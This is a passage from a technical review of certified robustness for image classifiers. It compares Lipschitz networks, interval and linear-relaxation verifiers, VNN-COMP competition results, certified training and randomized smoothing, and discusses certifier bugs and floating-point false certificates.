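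The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 on CIFAR-10, in percent, and includes strong earlier networks for comparison. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues. AOL is an older design that has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius when no synthetic images are used.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
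|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Size helped clean accuracy more than robustness. With synthetic images, the largest LipNeXt beat BRONet by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Without synthetic images, quadrupling the parameter count lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small data set.

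On ImageNet they trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
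| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report a 3-point improvement at 36/255, but over a BRONet trained without synthetic images. When trained with synthetic images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The 8-point improvement at radius 1 is more impressive, although the earlier network in that comparison was very small.

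### How tight the certificates are

Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so their results don't show how far LipNeXt's certified accuracy is below its adversarial accuracy. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRONet. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
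|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 69.9 to 76.1 | 55.3 to 69.7 | 40.4 to 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 40.0 to 47.3 | 28.7 to 41.0 | 19.4 to 35.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.0 | 29.2 to 36.3 | 19.7 to 31.7 | 12.3 to 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack grows from 6 points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 almost equals accuracy under AutoAttack at 72/255, so around that level of accuracy the certified radii are roughly half the distances at which AutoAttack succeeds. Part of the difference may be adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The rest is slack from using one global Lipschitz constant for every image.

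The gap also depends on the task. On a fully connected MNIST network, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of predictions as stable at radius 0.3, and their attacks failed to change 97.46%, a difference of 1.72 points. These figures include stable predictions that are incorrect. For a similar CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, the certificate covered 46.1% of predictions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found attacks that changed at least 33.4%, which leaves 20.5% undecided.

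### The price of a cheap certificate

These certificates don't help evaluate an existing network, because they require one designed and trained for the purpose, which is usually less accurate. The largest LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% with roughly one eightieth of the parameters. More data narrows the gap slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

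The radii are also small, especially for an evaluator who needs an $\ell_\infty$ figure. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 tables above. In one comparison by Lai and colleagues, no image had a margin above 2.0, which corresponds to a radius of 1.41. ImageNet images are much larger, so if all pixels change, an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only against changes below a tenth of an intensity level per pixel.

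Converting between norms also makes the bound much looser. The large BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. Covering that budget requires an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.435, slightly larger than the radius of 108/255 at which the network's certified accuracy is 42.5%. The certificate therefore guarantees less than 42.5%, although the network's adversarial accuracy may well be in the sixties.

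### When the certifier itself is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it contains errors. Tobler and colleagues examined the code of GloRo, a training method and certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021, and found errors that an adversary could exploit.

One error was in the power iteration, where the code added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This shrinks the result when a layer's weights are tiny. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. GloRo then computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about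 13%. Another error made the code certify, at any radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration, rounds every square root up and computes with exact fractions. Its certified accuracies were within 0.22 points of GloRo's on three normally trained networks, so the guarantee sacrificed almost no tightness. Because exact fractions are slow to compute with, bounding the constant took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, but each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

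Even this proof assumes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas deployed networks round every result. Murray ran the three networks from the earlier study in float32 (about seven significant digits) and looked for cases where rounding makes a verified certificate false. He found some for every network, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. He found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 when he used PGD to search among ordinary 8-bit images.

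An adversary who controls the weights can exploit rounding errors to obtain false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. With real numbers, these changes offset each other almost perfectly. In float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the cancellation leaves rounding errors that can be larger than the real signal. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

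Using a larger Lipschitz constant doesn't solve the problem, because rounding can move the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance for it. The lead $m_j(x)$ over each class $j$ must satisfy

$$m_j(x)>L_j\,\varepsilon+E_j,$$

where $E_j$ bounds the effect of rounding on that lead, both at the image and everywhere else in the ball. Running the network in the more precise float64 format as well shows how large the rounding error at the image really is, which allows a smaller $E_j$. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the unaltered networks.

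| Images | Clean | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1 | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The allowance reduces certified accuracy only slightly on the first two data sets but by more than half on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes this difference to the task. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, which can be 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10. For a network of the same architecture that recognizes handwritten characters, the ratio is 35, and the allowance reduced certified accuracy by less than one point.

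The method rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. It is also fast, because it runs Gram iteration in float64 and tracks the rounding error. Bounding the CIFAR-10 network's layer norms took 19.5 seconds, and each image took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The method certifies nothing if the network runs in float16, a format with about three significant digits.

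That limit matters for networks such as LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, an even coarser format. Neither certifier supports LipNeXt's architecture, and Brau and colleagues warn that its constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Small errors multiply with depth, so if each of the 64 matrix multiplications in LipNeXt's 32 blocks increased vector lengths by 0.1%, the constant would be about 1.07, and radii computed with a constant of 1 would be about 7% too large. An evaluator can guard against this part of the problem by running Gram iteration on the stored weights and using the product of the measured norms instead of 1.

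## Guaranteed lower bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

A Lipschitz certificate describes a whole network by one number, which is far too large for most networks not designed for it. Interval and linear bounds instead follow the norm ball around a single image through the layers. They benefit from every ReLU that stays on or off throughout that ball. They also apply to existing ReLU networks and handle $\ell_\infty$ budgets without a conversion from $\ell_2$.

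### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within $c\pm r$, where $c$ lists the centres of their ranges and $r$ the half-widths. At the first layer, $c$ is the image and every entry of $r$ is $\varepsilon$. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the outputs lie within $c'\pm r'$, where

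$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the linear classifier's calculation again, applied to every unit. With $l=c'-r'$ and $u=c'+r'$, a ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. At the last layer we bound the lead of the correct class over each other class. If all these lower limits are positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

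Computing the bound takes two matrix products per layer instead of the one in an ordinary forward pass, so it takes about two forward passes per image. On the CIFAR-10 test set, that is 20,000 passes, compared with a million for PGD-50.

Interval bounds can be loose because they treat related values as independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and let a layer compute their sum and their difference. If the next layer adds these two values, it gets $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2,2]$. Intervals give $[-4,4]$ because they allow the sum and the difference to reach 2 at the same time. The excess multiplies from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals inside parts of some MNIST networks, the bounds on the final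 scores moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a function of the pixels. A ReLU whose input $z$ has a range with $l\ge0$ simply outputs $z$, and one with $u\le0$ outputs zero. Only an unstable unit, with $l<0<u$, needs approximating, and two straight lines enclose it:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

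The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through zero, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. For one image and one wrong class, the calculation runs backwards through the network:

1. Find a range $[l,u]$ for the input of every ReLU.
2. Write the lead of the correct class as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and by its upper line if the weight is negative.
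4. Substitute the previous layer's formula for $z$, and repeat until only pixels remain. The lead is then at least $a\cdot x+d$ for some weights $a$ and constant $d$.
5. Compute the minimum of this linear function over the ball around the image $x_0$, which is $a\cdot x_0+d-\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. If it is positive, that class cannot overtake the correct one.

In the example with the sum and the difference, the terms in $x_2$ cancel during the fourth step, and the result is exact.

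Fast-Lin, an early version of this method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, $u/(u-l)$. CROWN sets the lower slope separately for each unit. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, shows that Fast-Lin is a special case and that adaptive slopes certify larger radii. It also extends the method to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

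### Why the slopes need optimizing

Take a single input $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and the margin

$$1.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1).$$

The margin is 0.5 for $x$ between 0 and 1 and larger for negative $x$, so its true minimum is 0.5 and the prediction is safe.

Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU's output in $[0,1]$ and the second's in $[0,2]$, so the lower bound is $1.5+0-2=-0.5$. The proof fails because it combines the first unit's lowest output, which requires $x\le0$, with the second unit's highest, which requires $x=1$.

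For the linear bound, $x+1$ is never negative, so the second ReLU is exactly $x+1$. The first is unstable and has a positive weight, so $\alpha x$ replaces it:

$$1.5+\alpha x-(x+1)=0.5-(1-\alpha)\,x .$$

This is lowest at $x=1$, where it equals $\alpha-0.5$.

| Bound | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 |
| Linear, slope 0 | −0.5 |
| Linear, slope ½ (Fast-Lin) | 0 |
| Linear, slope 1 | 0.5 |
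| True minimum | 0.5 |

CROWN's usual rule picks slope 1 if $u>-l$ and slope 0 if $u<-l$, since that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here $u=-l$ and the areas are equal, yet one choice proves the prediction safe and the other does no better than intervals. The unit's range alone doesn't determine which slope is better. If the margin were $0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with the same range, slope 0 would give the exact minimum of 0.5, while slope 1 would give −0.5.

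The optimized version, α-CROWN, therefore treats the slopes as parameters and raises the lower bound by gradient ascent. In the example, the bound is $\alpha-0.5$, so the ascent moves $\alpha$ to 1. Because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, one can stop the optimization at any point and keep the guarantee.

### Time and memory

Most of the computation in a linear relaxation is spent on the first step, finding the ranges of the hidden units. The upper and lower limits of each range need separate backward calculations, so a network with 10,000 units beyond its first hidden layer can need 20,000 of them per image, compared with 100 passes for PGD-50. The last layer adds one calculation per wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Optimizing the slopes repeats much of this computation at every iteration.

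CROWN-IBP, a hybrid method, reduces computation by using intervals for the hidden ranges and linear bounds only for the final leads. On CIFAR-10 it takes roughly 11 passes per image, about a ninth of the work of PGD-50, but the loose interval ranges also loosen the linear bounds.

A GPU can run thousands of backward calculations together, so memory is often a tighter limit than time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured CROWN using 26.8 GB of memory on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, with 2,048 inputs per batch. The weights of that layer took about 4 GB. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory on each, but in deeper networks their version had to use intervals for some hidden ranges, which caused the large errors described above. Dividing only the stored weights reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% and left every bound unchanged.

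### The barrier for layer-by-layer relaxations

Some networks defeat these methods whatever the slopes. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1,1]$ and let the margin be

$$2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, so the true minimum is 0.5. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. These lines add up to $x_1+2$, which can reach 3, so the lower bound is −0.5. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5.

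A linear program can use both lower lines, slope 0 and slope 1, at once. Together with the upper line they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over a given range. The triangle also gives −0.5 here. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that no verifier in a family that includes Fast-Lin, CROWN and several methods based on dual problems can give a tighter bound than the best triangle relaxation.

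They then measured how far bounds could improve before reaching that limit. They solved the linear programs exactly for every hidden unit and every wrong class, which took more than 22 CPU-years over all their experiments. The table gives their results as accuracy in percent for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The greedy relaxation computes each bound in one backward pass with preset slopes. The exact solver ran for up to an hour per image.

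| Training | Budget | Clean | PGD | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Greedy relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 97.95 | 89.94 | 86.52 | 73.59 | 64.89 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95 | 79.63 | 51.33 | 34.30 | 24.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 98.47 | 95.83 | 94.22 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67 | 84.14 | 65.63 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.91 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |

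On the adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.1, the greedy relaxation's lower bound is 55 points below accuracy under PGD. The best relaxation narrows that gap by only 10 points, and better slopes can't close the rest. On the last network, which was trained for provable robustness, the exact solver finished on every image, so 85.55% is the true adversarial accuracy. The best relaxation comes within three points of it, and PGD overstates it by about one point.

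The gap is just as clear when measured in distance. On ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the relaxations certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which PGD succeeded, and on CIFAR-10 the radii were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These comparisons used only ten images per data set because the linear programs took so long.

### Ways past the barrier

The triangle uses only the range of a unit's input $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives tighter inequalities without considering several units at once. In the example, $x_1\le1$ implies

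$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\le1+x_2,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le1-x_2 .$$

These add up to 2, so the lower limit on the margin becomes exactly 0.5.

Semidefinite relaxations account for interactions between units. They describe a ReLU output $y$ by $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and $y(y-z)=0$, and then relax the matrix of products between all pairs of values. For 10,000 units this matrix has 100 million entries, which rules out large networks. Salman and colleagues add that it is unclear how to extend the method to operations such as max-pooling.

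Most progress has come from branch and bound. When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and handles its "on" and "off" cases separately, so the unit needs no approximation in either. In the example, if both units are on, their outputs add up to $2x_1\le2$. If only one is on, it outputs at most 2. Checking the cases proves the margin of 0.5. The number of cases can double with every split, so each image needs a time limit.

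The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds each split to the linear bound through a multiplier $\beta$ that it optimizes along with the slopes. This avoids solving a separate linear program for each case, and a GPU can bound thousands of cases together. If the network has only a few inputs, the verifier can instead cut the input box into smaller boxes, over which all the relaxations are tighter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Verifiers of image classifiers split ReLUs because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving every side of its input box just once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

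### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on common problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

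One set of problems uses the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues, whose solver took days on some of the problems and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in less than two minutes each.

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on image classifiers. Each problem is one image, or one set of altered pixels, with a budget.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
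|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so the perfect result is no evidence that verifiers can handle a network of that size at the usual perturbation budgets. The ResNets are a better guide, although they were trained with CROWN bounds to make proofs easier. The transformers have only two or three layers and were tested at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

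The shares in the last three rows are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those problems, had removed the images that a plain linear relaxation could easily prove robust. For the transformers, the team had also removed the images that PGD could successfully attack.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. On networks that detect malware, it proved 120 problems, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. It proved 54 on the collision-avoidance networks, compared with the winner's 139, and 161 on small sentence classifiers, compared with 418. It proved none on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks, but it ran without a GPU and those benchmarks didn't include the easy images.

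Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect, although some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. SobolBox's "proofs" are based on sampled outputs and are unsound by its own description. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result needs confirmation from a second verifier, because few of those problems had an adversarial example that could expose a mistake, and ten of ACT's answers on other problems were counted as incorrect.

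### Training networks that are easy to verify

The most effective way to get a tight bound is to train the network for it. Certified training computes the loss as if the correct class's leads over the other classes were all at their lower bounds at once, then minimizes that loss. Because this loss is at least as high as the worst loss in the perturbation ball, reducing it makes the robustness proof succeed.

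Intervals, the loosest of these bounds, give the best training results. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, cite work that blames the tighter relaxations for a loss surface that is less smooth and sometimes discontinuous. Recent methods weaken the interval loss to preserve accuracy. SABR applies intervals only to a small box around an adversarial example found by PGD. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss under PGD:

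$$\mathcal{L}=\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} .$$

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with different methods and verified each version by branch and bound. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack was AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks, and PGD combined with a branch-and-bound attack for the others.

| Images and budget | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
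|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 46.78 | about 0 | 33.16 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |
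| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 28.49 |

For the networks trained with pure IBP, certified accuracy is within 0.2 points of accuracy under attack, so the adversarial accuracy is known almost exactly. For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier gives practically no lower bound. The "about 0" figure is based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust in 1,000 seconds. Ten failures alone are compatible with a true certified share of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, but the verifier also proved none of the ten images robust for two kinds of adversarial training at every budget tested, including two budgets on MNIST. These methods are therefore unlikely to give a useful guaranteed lower bound for an existing RobustBench network.

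### What the guarantee costs

Ladner and colleagues list results for six newer networks, trained with MTL-IBP and verified on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Images are undecided if verification ran out of time, and the upper end of each range in the last column counts them as robust. All figures are percentages.

| Images and budget | Width | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Adversarial accuracy |
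|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.0 to 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.3 to 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.5 to 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.6 to 35.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.8 to 30.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.4 to 32.4 |

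With ordinary training, a seven-layer network of the standard width reaches 91.27% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.96% on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified training thus lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points at 2/255 and 34 points at 8/255, and on Tiny-ImageNet by about 7 points. On MNIST it lowers clean accuracy by about one point, even at a perturbation size of 0.3.

The wide network at 2/255 has higher clean accuracy and may be more robust, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower because the verifier left one image in seven undecided. Ranking the two networks by certified accuracy would therefore partly reflect how easy they are to verify.

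The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took 832 hours, 183 of them on the standard network at 2/255. AutoAttack needed just under five hours for the same number of images on a ResNet-18, on different hardware. Much of the verification time has little effect on the results. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for a group of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

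Published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new images, because researchers commonly tune training settings on the test set. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on the test set.

They also tuned each method far more thoroughly than its inventors had, which shrank the differences between old and new methods. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%. The best published IBP result from 2021 was 34.97% certified accuracy. Five years of work at this perturbation size have raised clean accuracy by several points and certified accuracy by less than one. The strongest adversarially trained networks, which use far more training data, reach about 70% accuracy under PGD.

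## Lower bounds for classifiers smoothed with noise

Interval and linear bounds prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, and networks trained to make proofs easy lose accuracy. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box. It classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The winning class's share of the votes determines an $\ell_2$ radius within which the prediction cannot change. The method works with networks of any size or architecture, provided they classify noisy images well.

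### From votes to a radius

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the original network chooses, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

If the winning class has probability $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

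as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, for example, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the centre of the noise, but the shifted noise distribution still overlaps the original, so the votes can change only gradually. Among all networks with a winning share of $p$ at $x$, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half exactly when the inequality above holds. Because such a network can exist, $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no decision and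 the radius is the true distance to the boundary.

This bound is closely related to a Lipschitz certificate. For each class, $\Phi^{-1}$ of its probability is a function of the image with Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$. That constant depends only on the noise, not on the network's weights, depth or architecture.

### The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier

Suppose a network $f$ misclassifies a small region near an image, and 0.1% of the image's noisy copies fall in that region. The correct class then gets 99.9% of the votes, and with $\sigma=0.25$ the smoothed classifier $g$ has a certified radius of 0.77. The region may still come within 0.01 of the image, so an adversary could fool $f$ with a tiny change. Certified accuracy from smoothing is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial accuracy of $g$, but gives no bound for $f$.

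A deployed system therefore has the guarantee only if it predicts by the vote. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so an adversary just inside the radius can still bring the actual vote close to a tie and make the program abstain.

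Most existing networks also classify noisy images badly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that with $\sigma=0.5$, smoothing a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise gave a certified accuracy of only 8.4%, even at radius zero. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised the figure from 0.4% to 56.5%. Hu and colleagues mention later work that uses diffusion models to remove the noise before classification, but the certificate then covers the denoiser and classifier together.

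More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| $\ell_2$ radius | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this seven-year-old result is still well above the largest LipNeXt's 22.4%, although LipNeXt's guarantee doesn't depend on chance and takes a single pass to compute.

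### What the votes cost

No program can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then use $n$ fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit for that class's probability. If the limit is above one half, they use it in place of $p$ in the formula. Otherwise, their procedure abstains.

Even a unanimous vote among $n$ copies shows only that $p\ge\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure probability. The table gives the resulting radii for $\alpha=0.001$, along with those for a vote in which 90% of the copies agree.

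| Noisy copies | Radius, 90% agree | Radius, all agree | Passes compared with PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76σ | 1.50σ | 1 times |
| 1,000 | 1.11σ | 2.46σ | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 1.23σ | 3.20σ | 100 times |
| 100,000 | 1.26σ | 3.81σ | 1,000 times |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, that is a billion passes, compared with a million for PGD-50. Half of PGD's passes are backward passes, which take longer, but counting each as two forward passes still leaves smoothing with about 670 times as many. One CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on their 110-layer network, so the whole test set would take almost 42 hours. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and they certified only 500, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. According to Hu and colleagues, most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because certification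 takes so long.

Hu and colleagues also object that a failure probability of 0.1% is too high where security is critical, and that lowering it takes far more noisy copies. The second point is overstated. For a unanimous vote, reducing $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, because the limit depends on $\log(\alpha)/n$.

### Fewer votes

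Large radii need many copies (third column of the table), but an ordinary majority needs far fewer (second column). With 90% agreement, reducing the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius by only 12%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that two to three orders of magnitude fewer copies are enough, with minimal loss. Two orders seems reasonable for moderate radii. Three would leave 100 copies and shrink the radius in the same example by 40%.

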